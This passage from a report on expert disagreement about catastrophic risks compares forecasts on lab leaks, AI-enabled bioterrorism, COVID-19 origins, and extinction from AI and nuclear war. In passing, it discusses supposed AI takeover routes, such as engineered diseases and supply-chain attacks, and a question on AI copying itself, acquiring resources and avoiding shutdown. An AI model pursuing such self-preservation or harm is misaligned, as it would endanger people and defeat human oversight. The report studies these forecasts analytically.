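| Chance of a pandemic or outbreak per worker-year | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 170 | 1 in 4 trillion to 1 in 330 billion | 2 billion |

The two sides disagreed least where they had data. In the American reports, one side counted four infections and the other fewer than one, a fourfold difference. The rest of the 700-fold difference comes from which records they used. The American reports count everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they go in, while the research institute counted hours of work. The choice of unit also matters. Fouchier's laboratory had ten workers, and the gap is 40 million when measured per laboratory-year, instead of two billion.

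The vaccine and drug figures come from studies of influenza patients, but Fouchier says he assumed the factor of ten. The two reductions of a hundredfold each, which together account for four of the nine orders of magnitude, rest on assumptions about how well the precautions would work in an accident that hasn't happened.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed every step. A record with no infections doesn't show that the rate is close to zero, because by a standard rule the true rate could be as high as three divided by the years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15%, only slightly below their own figure of 0.2%. They also argued that many of the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the risk again for those precautions counts them twice. They thought,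 based on clinical data, that vaccines and drugs would cut the spread from an infected worker by a factor of five to eight instead of 100, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

The last condition matters most, because multiplying the reductions treats them as independent. Treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose that together they cut the spread 10,000-fold when staff notice and do nothing when staff don't, and that staff miss one infection in ten. The average chance of spread is then

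0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1001

of what it would be without precautions, a tenfold reduction instead of a 10,000-fold one. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave real examples of accidents that bypass a laboratory's defences. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. They had already listed reasons why it might be too high, such as better precautions in the laboratories that do this work. They agreed that an assessment should allow for these, but left impartial assessors to decide by how much. Fouchier may well have been right that his laboratory was much safer than average, but his estimate of one in several trillion is believable only if the whole chain of assumptions behind it is almost certainly correct. A regulator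 who was 99% sure of Fouchier's calculation, and gave Lipsitch and Inglesby's the other 1%, should put the risk at about 1% of their estimate, which is still 20 million times his.

The two sides also disagreed about how many people a pandemic would kill. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed it would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. That gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although they published a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion. Fouchier called these infection and death rates unrealistic but didn't offer his own. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

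Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites laboratory accidents as a case where experts with similar models reach vastly different results. But this case is extreme. Fouchier wrote because he thought the earlier estimate was badly wrong, and he disclosed funding for the research in question. The factor of two billion isn't comparable to the quartile ratios from surveys, because two opponents in a dispute aren't a sample of their profession.

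### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group, made up of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the chance that an attack or accident would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). The group then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI had reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

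The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their strongest models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters' results were similar. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

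The institute later questioned 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters in connection with a trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. This is odd, because AI had by then passed the test, which was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, and the new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the new group hadn't heard about the test or didn't think it mattered much. Alternatively, people may give higher numbers when they imagine a specific capability than after they see it arrive.

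The forecasters also disagreed very widely, which the medians don't show. The 25th percentile was 0.005% a year, or one such outbreak every 20,000 years, and the 75th was 1%, or one every 100 years, a quartile ratio of 200. If the risk stays the same each year, the quartiles for a century are about 0.5% and 63%, a ratio of 127. This is much higher than the ratio of about 20 for the main AI extinction question in 2023, and closer to the 200 for the version with a 100-year limit.

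Individual uncertainty seems smaller than this. Righetti estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group would cause an epidemic, then asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his estimate. The typical reviewer gave 0.1%, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%. If that uncertainty is lognormally distributed, its middle half spans a factor of about seven. The comparison is rough, because Righetti asked about only one kind of attack and the reviewers had already seen his figure of 0.15%.

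### What the trial changed

The trial, run by a nonprofit called Active Site, tested the forecasters' predictions. It had 153 beginners attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish three core tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least, although these groups of forecasters were small. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the stronger ones available since.

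The forecasts for the trial served the same purpose as the seed questions in the ice-sheet studies, and the 15 people who did best on them can be compared with the full group. Their median estimate for an outbreak was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a quartile ratio of 73. Even the people with the best record on a closely related question disagreed widely about the risk.

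Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of the middle half of the answers narrowed substantially. Because the forecasters received the trial results and the other forecasts together, it isn't clear whether the results persuaded them or they moved towards the group.

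### An epidemic that has already happened

Experts can still disagree after an event is over. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists from 47 countries how likely it was that the virus had passed to people naturally from animals. To protect experts from pressure, the survey was anonymous and excluded countries that Freedom House rates as not free, including China. About 15% of those invited completed it.

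The experts' median probability for a natural origin was 90%, and the mean was 77%. The middle half of the answers ran from about 65% to 95%, judging from a chart of individual answers. Forty-two experts gave more than 95%, nine gave exactly 50%, and 23 gave below 50%. Virologists had a higher mean than epidemiologists, at 82% versus 72%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The quartile ratio is about 1.5 for a natural origin, where most answers are high, but about 7 for some other origin, where the quartiles are about 5% and 35%. In odds, the ratio is about 10 in both cases. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports almost the same average, 74% for a natural origin, from more than 50 superforecasters after long online discussions.

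Time hasn't settled the question because the evidence is missing. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that resistance from the Chinese government has delayed the investigation. About half of the experts Ackerman surveyed thought major gaps in knowledge remained, and only 12% thought no more research was necessary.

The dispute about the past also affects forecasts, since the origin of COVID-19 determines the base rate for human-caused epidemics. If COVID-19 is the only candidate in 50 years, an expert who gives a research accident a 5% chance would count 0.05 such epidemics in that time, or 0.1% per year. One who gives it 35% would get 0.7% per year. This could explain why their forecasts differ by a factor of seven, but not by a factor of 200. The survey's average for an accident, 21%, gives 0.4% per year, close to the median forecast of 0.3%. The list of candidates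 is also disputed, since some people trace a 1977 influenza epidemic to a laboratory and Fouchier disagrees.

### Whether base rates narrow the disagreement

Experts agree more when they have seen the same relevant data. After seeing the results of Active Site's trial, the 65 forecasters predicted what percentage of beginners with AI would succeed if someone repeated it. The middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026, a ratio of 1.25, and from 8% to 15% for 2030, a ratio of 1.9. The same ratio was 200 for the original group's answers about an outbreak. The second survey narrowed those answers, but the group had no comparable result to start from.

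The gap between domain experts and superforecasters is also smaller for natural pandemics, which have a longer record than engineered ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts from the 2022 tournament into yearly risks of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. For the period up to 2030, the domain experts' estimate was 4.5 times the superforecasters' for engineered pathogens and twice theirs for other pathogens. For 2030 to 2050, the ratios were about six and 3.5. These figures compare the two groups' typical answers, so they don't measure disagreement within each group.

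A record of past events narrows disagreement less when experts dispute whether it applies. Attacks with biological agents have happened dozens of times, yet Boddie's panel still disagreed widely about how likely a large one was. Laboratory infections are also on record, but they are only the first step towards a pandemic, and Fouchier and his critics differed mostly over the later steps.

### The spread in numbers

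The COVID-19 quartiles are estimates from the published chart, and the row groups everything other than a natural origin as one outcome. The last column comes from the quartile ratio, as before.

| Question and respondents | Median | Middle half | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028; 77 experts and superforecasters | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% | 200 | about 1.7 |
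| The same; the 15 who best predicted the trial | 0.18% | 0.01% to 0.725% | 73 | about 1.4 |
| Beginners with AI who succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026; 65 experts and superforecasters | 7% | 6% to 7.5% | 1.25 | about 0.1 |
| The same in 2030 | 11% | 8% to 15% | 1.9 | about 0.2 |
| COVID-19 did not have a natural origin; 168 experts, 2024 | 10% | about 5% to 35% | about 7 | about 0.6 |

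## One tournament that asked the same people about AI, nuclear war and pandemics

Each study above put its own questions to its own experts, so a wider spread of answers in one could come from its method instead of its subject. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, largely avoids this problem. It asked the same 169 people how likely AI, nuclear weapons, and natural events such as asteroid impacts each were to wipe out humanity, using the same definition of extinction and the same three dates for each danger. It is the closest test so far of whether experts disagree more about AI than about other risks.

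### Who took part

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks and nine in climate, while 15 studied threats to humanity in general. These counts vary slightly between analyses, possibly because some experts are listed with more than one specialty in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, the public archive of the tournament's code and anonymised answers.

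These experts are not a representative sample of their professions. The institute recruited through universities, companies, blogs, Twitter and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may well have been more worried than their colleagues, so comparisons between risks are more reliable than any single answer.

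### Four rounds and an unusual reward

Ezra Karger, who led the project, said his team spent about six months writing definitions (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The definition of an AI catastrophe alone took up about three pages. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants therefore didn't have to decide for themselves whether a permanent loss of human power counted, unlike respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who did.

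Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields. In the next round, the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the last round everyone looked at other teams' work. Participants could revise their forecasts in each round, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the best forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for such long-range questions, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the institute instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. The institute also gave prizes for good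 explanations.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for understanding each other, which isn't the same as being right. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that this was because they predicted other superforecasters more accurately. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their higher scores may only show that they know each other well.

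The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey shortly afterwards, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour completely and cheaply, or transform the world to a similar extent. The AI probabilities are therefore out of date. The tournament can still show whether opinion in 2022 was more divided about AI than about other dangers, but not whether it is today.

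### What each group expected

The table gives the median forecasts from the final round. The expert rows cover only people who specialise in the danger in question.

| Danger and group | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI: experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
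| Nuclear weapons: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens: superforecasters | – | – | 0.01% | – | – | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogens: experts | – | – | 1% | – | – | 3% |
| Natural pathogens: superforecasters | – | – | 0.0018% | – | – | 1% |
| Natural pathogens: experts | – | – | 0.01% | – | – | 0.85% |
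| Other natural causes: superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |

The pathogen figures are weaker evidence than the rest. The institute asked about these outcomes only in surveys before and after the tournament, and participants did not debate them. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, seven biosecurity experts completed the final survey, half as many as completed the first.

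The biosecurity experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no biological attacks that kill 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters' medians added up to 0.19 such attacks. Yet the experts put the chance that engineered pathogens kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 almost four times as high as the superforecasters did. They may have been thinking of accidents, attacks by AI systems or the years after 2050. Or they may not have checked their overall estimates against the ways such a disaster could happen.

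The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Although their probabilities differed by a factor of eight, experts and superforecasters largely agreed about where extra effort should go. When the institute asked how they would divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The institute also asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Nuclear weapons came ahead of AI only in the answers superforecasters gave after the tournament.

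### The gap between the groups and the spread within them

The table below shows the gap between experts and superforecasters, measured as the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median. It does not show how much the experts disagreed with one another.

| Danger | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 200 | 37 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 20 | 12 | 7.4 | 2 |
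| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 100 | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 5.6 | 0.85 |
| Other natural causes | – | – | about 1 | – |

The gap between domain experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction by 2100 is practically the same for AI as for nuclear weapons, and far larger for engineered pathogens, so it isn't a sign that AI is unusual. AI stands out only in the forecasts for earlier dates and for catastrophes.

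On natural causes other than disease, both groups' medians were about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every danger, and suggested that the groups agreed because the record of asteroid impacts gives everyone a base rate. But individual forecasts in the institute's data varied enormously despite the shared base rate. Leaving out answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of all participants' forecasts ran from about 0.000015% to 1%, a factor of about 66,000.

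The gap between the groups is also smaller among people who were good at predicting other people's forecasts. In the top fifth on that measure, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the superforecasters and 0.24% for the AI experts, a factor of less than three. Only five AI experts were in that top fifth, so this doesn't show that the low estimates are right. Experts who already thought like superforecasters may also have found the superforecasters' answers easier to predict.

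### Different disagreements behind the same factor of eight

Experts estimated a chance of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did for AI and about seven times as high for nuclear weapons, but the reasons for the two gaps differ. Dividing a group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe shows roughly how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to end in extinction. The result is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

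The implied chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill nearly everyone is 1.9% for superforecasters and 6.9% for experts, a factor of 3.7. Their forecasts of the catastrophe itself differ by only a factor of two. For AI, the catastrophe forecasts differ by a factor of 5.6, but the groups are closer on the chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The groups therefore disagree mostly about how deadly a nuclear catastrophe would be, whereas on AI they disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen at all.

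The written arguments fit this reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* identifies nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, as a major source of disagreement about extinction. Some participants thought even a small war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The models are untested, and researchers have to judge how well volcanic eruptions stand in for burning cities. Sceptics added that many scientists who study nuclear winter have campaigned for arms control. They also argued that some people would survive in the Southern Hemisphere, on remote islands or in the Arctic.

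Participants also disagreed about base rates for nuclear war, although nuclear weapons have existed for almost 80 years. Some counted two hostile uses, some counted one by treating Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a single event, and some counted none by excluding world wars. Most said the base rate of a nuclear catastrophe was zero, since neither bombing killed a tenth of humanity, but they disagreed about how to forecast something that has never happened. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the result "by an order of magnitude, or even more".

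Some participants counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis instead. If there were ten near misses and each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war was about 10%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 65%. Nobody can tell from the historical record which assumption is closer to the truth.

Participants debating AI had no comparable record to argue about. Hadshar lists two central disagreements, over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Sceptics again used the argument about remote populations, adding that an AI would have little reason to devote resources to killing them. Their opponents replied that an AI would have many possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

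Karger found that people who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for others. He suggested that people may disagree about how fragile the world is in general. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about AI would remain even if everyone agreed about the technology.

### The raw answers on a logarithmic scale

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reports that AI experts' forecasts of extinction by the earliest date ran from one in 100 billion to one in ten. That is only the full range, but the blogger had also taken the base-10 logarithm of every answer in the institute's data, and calculated the interquartile range and standard deviation of these logarithms for each group. On this scale, an interquartile range of 1 means a quartile ratio of 10.

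Within every group, forecasts for each danger differed by at least an order of magnitude, and often by much more. The superforecasters' answers were more spread out for AI than for nuclear weapons or natural causes. Their highest forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times their lowest nonzero forecast. The 15 experts on threats in general agreed most closely, and their answers about AI by 2100 varied by only one or two orders of magnitude. In a parallel survey of the public, the interquartile range was much wider for AI than for the other dangers, but the standard deviation was about the same for all of them.

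Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers for 2100 that were orders of magnitude away from the rest. The other 27 answers were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in 1,000 and near certainty. An even spread over those three orders of magnitude would have a median of 3.2%, close to the group's actual median of 3%, and a quartile ratio of about 30. That ratio is slightly higher than the ratio of about 20 for the main extinction question in the 2023 survey.

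The nuclear experts were the exception, since titotal found them slightly further apart on nuclear weapons than on AI. This result may be wrong, because titotal gives their median forecasts of nuclear extinction as 0.075%, 1.2% and 3% for the three dates, while the institute gives 0.02%, 0.12% and 0.55%. titotal's figures for 2050 and 2100 are almost identical to the AI experts' medians for AI, as titotal also noticed. One possible explanation is that the calculation swapped the nuclear experts' answers about AI and nuclear weapons. If so, the spreads may have been swapped too, and the nuclear experts would be more divided about AI than about nuclear weapons, like the superforecasters. Even if the figures are right, the exception is weak evidence because the group had only 13 or 14 people.

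### Most of the extra disagreement is among people who see little danger

The institute also concluded that participants disagreed less about nuclear risks than about AI. The combined answers of all the experts and superforecasters support this. Leaving out zeros, the middle 90% of forecasts of nuclear extinction by 2100 ran from 0.0007% to 4%, a factor of about 5,600. For extinction from AI, the range was 0.0001% to 37%, a factor of about 390,000. These ranges include the gap between experts and superforecasters, but that gap is about the same for both risks, so it explains little of why the AI range is wider.

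Nearly all of the extra width in the AI estimates comes from the low end. The 95th percentile was about 40 times the median for both AI and nuclear weapons, but the 5th percentile was about 140 times below the median for nuclear weapons and more than 10,000 times below it for AI. This is partly arithmetic, because the AI median was 1% and so no estimate could be more than 100 times higher. Still, people who were more worried than average didn't disagree much more about AI than about nuclear war. The main difference was that some people considered the danger from AI practically nonexistent, and their estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude.

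Whether such a person says one in a million or one in a billion matters little for most decisions. But on a logarithmic scale, that difference is as large as the difference between 0.1% and 100%, so although this scale suits small probabilities best, it can also exaggerate how much a disagreement matters.

Answers of exactly zero make the comparison less certain. Seven of 163 people gave AI a zero chance of causing extinction by 2100, and ten of 161 said the same of nuclear weapons. They probably meant that the risk was extremely small. Leaving out these zeros makes opinion about nuclear weapons look more united than it was. If they were included, the 5th percentile would be zero for nuclear weapons but not for AI, so the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th could be calculated only for AI.

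### Why people disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100

Participants agreed more about AI's capabilities in the next few years than about its long-term dangers, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. But their forecasts of extinction caused by AI were further apart for 2030 than for 2100. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million, while their highest first-round answer was 21.9%.

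Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two experts agree that advanced AI, once it exists, has a 10% chance of causing extinction soon afterwards. The first gives it a one in 10,000 chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2100, while the second gives it 10% and 90%. Their probabilities of extinction are then

- by 2030: 0.001% and 1%, which differ by a factor of 1,000
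- by 2100: 5% and 9%, which differ by a factor of 1.8

For AI, the gap between the groups' medians shrank from 200 in 2030 to about 8 in 2100. For nuclear weapons it shrank much less, from 20 to about 7. This may be because nuclear weapons already exist, so people can't disagree about when they will arrive.

Some of the disagreement about AI's danger this century seems to be about timing. Among people who answered the survey after the tournament, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, a factor of nine. When the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour exists by 2070, the medians for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%, a factor of six. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, a factor of 2.3. This is only partial evidence, because the questions with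 the 2070 assumption didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

Timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These believers also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues think people may look for evidence that supports their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They also report that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and later checks to follow the questions that events can settle.

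### Percentages and odds

The institute also tested whether the answer format matters, using a separate sample of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the corresponding percentage answers.

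This is by far the largest framing effect in any of the studies described here, much larger than the effect of replacing "tasks" with "occupations" in the survey of AI researchers. But the experiment introduced the odds format and the examples together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop. People who have just read about lightning and the chance of a newborn becoming president may decide that extinction must be rarer still. Alternatively, the percentage box may have pushed the first answers up, as critics suspected it did in the 2023 survey.

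The lower answers aren't obviously better. An extinction risk of 1 in 15 million from all causes is about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 23,000 for natural causes other than disease. The college graduates probably had no settled number and took one from whatever they saw in the survey.

The answer format changed the relative sizes of the estimates much less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. If experts react similarly, the format could make all their extinction estimates far too high or too low while barely changing which danger they fear most.

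The institute didn't repeat the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Both groups should be less easily swayed, because many experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the answers by a factor of several hundred. It could also change the spread, if people with firm opinions kept their numbers while others gave much lower ones.

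### The spread in numbers

The first row leaves out two outliers and assumes that the other answers are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. The other rows combine experts from every field with superforecasters and leave out answers of zero. The last two columns of those rows are estimates based on the middle 90% of answers and the same bell-curve assumption as before. The estimate for AI is especially rough because its low answers are much further from the median than its high ones.

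| Question and respondents | Median | Range of answers | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100; AI experts | 3% | most between 0.1% and nearly 100% | about 30 | about 0.9 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100; all participants | 1% | middle 90%: 0.0001% to 37% | roughly 200 | roughly 1.7 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100; all participants | 0.1% | middle 90%: 0.0007% to 4% | roughly 35 | roughly 1.1 |
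| Extinction from natural causes other than disease by 2100; all participants | 0.005% | middle 90%: 0.000015% to 1% | roughly 100 | roughly 1.5 |

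## Whether argument or track record narrows disagreement about AI

Karger and colleagues reported that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly changed anyone's mind about AI. Some readers thought this was a poor test because participants also had to cover many other subjects, and the sceptics may never have heard the case for concern made well. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore gave a smaller group eight weeks to argue only about AI.

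### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

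The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Both sides debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

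They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, but argument caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

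Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible causes of the disagreement. The two sides might misunderstand each other, expect different events by 2030, expect different things in the long run, or disagree about how the world works in general.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence that the groups did not misunderstand each other in their summary, but "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's main arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. People can also repeat an argument correctly without seeing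 why anyone finds it convincing.

### Looking for an event that would settle it

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for events that might bring the two sides closer together, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate each participant's probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because a person's current estimate has to be the average of the probabilities with and without the event, weighted by how likely the event is.

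The best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair for this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reaches this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
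| Chance of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The organisers combined the two chances in the first row with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

or one point less than now, a reduction of 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. For two estimates p and q, their measure works out as

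disagreement = (p − q) × ln(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

Disagreement here is the sum of what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, with forecasts scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. Blake and Yael's disagreement is now 1.13. It would rise to 1.60 if METR reaches this conclusion and fall to 0.92 if it doesn't, so the expected disagreement is 1.07.

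Even then, Blake and Yael would not converge on a middle estimate. If METR doesn't reach this conclusion, Yael will worry a little less and Blake will hardly change his mind. If it does, they will be further apart. Yael can't expect the gap to shrink, because by her own probabilities her later estimate will average 22.9%, the same as today. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation also gives weight to Blake's lower probability that METR will reach this conclusion.

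Similarly, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise that estimate to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people would already disagree less if they knew of a single question likely to close most of the gap.

Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, with medians of 10% for the concerned group and 20% for the sceptics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 probably settles that question. But by the participants' own answers, the result should leave the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe at 20% instead of 24%, and the sceptics' at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who think like them would change their minds. If three of five named safety researchers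 halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change.

People may not be good at predicting what would change their minds, though. Concerned participants estimated the chance of catastrophe after two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour. They also often expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet some then lowered their estimates because of policymakers' growing interest.

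### The next thousand years

The two sides agreed about how capable AI will become. Asked how likely AI is to outperform people by 2100 at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, the median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to improve slowly, and businesses to take a long time to adopt new technology.

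The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Each figure below is a separate median, so the periods don't add up to the total.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

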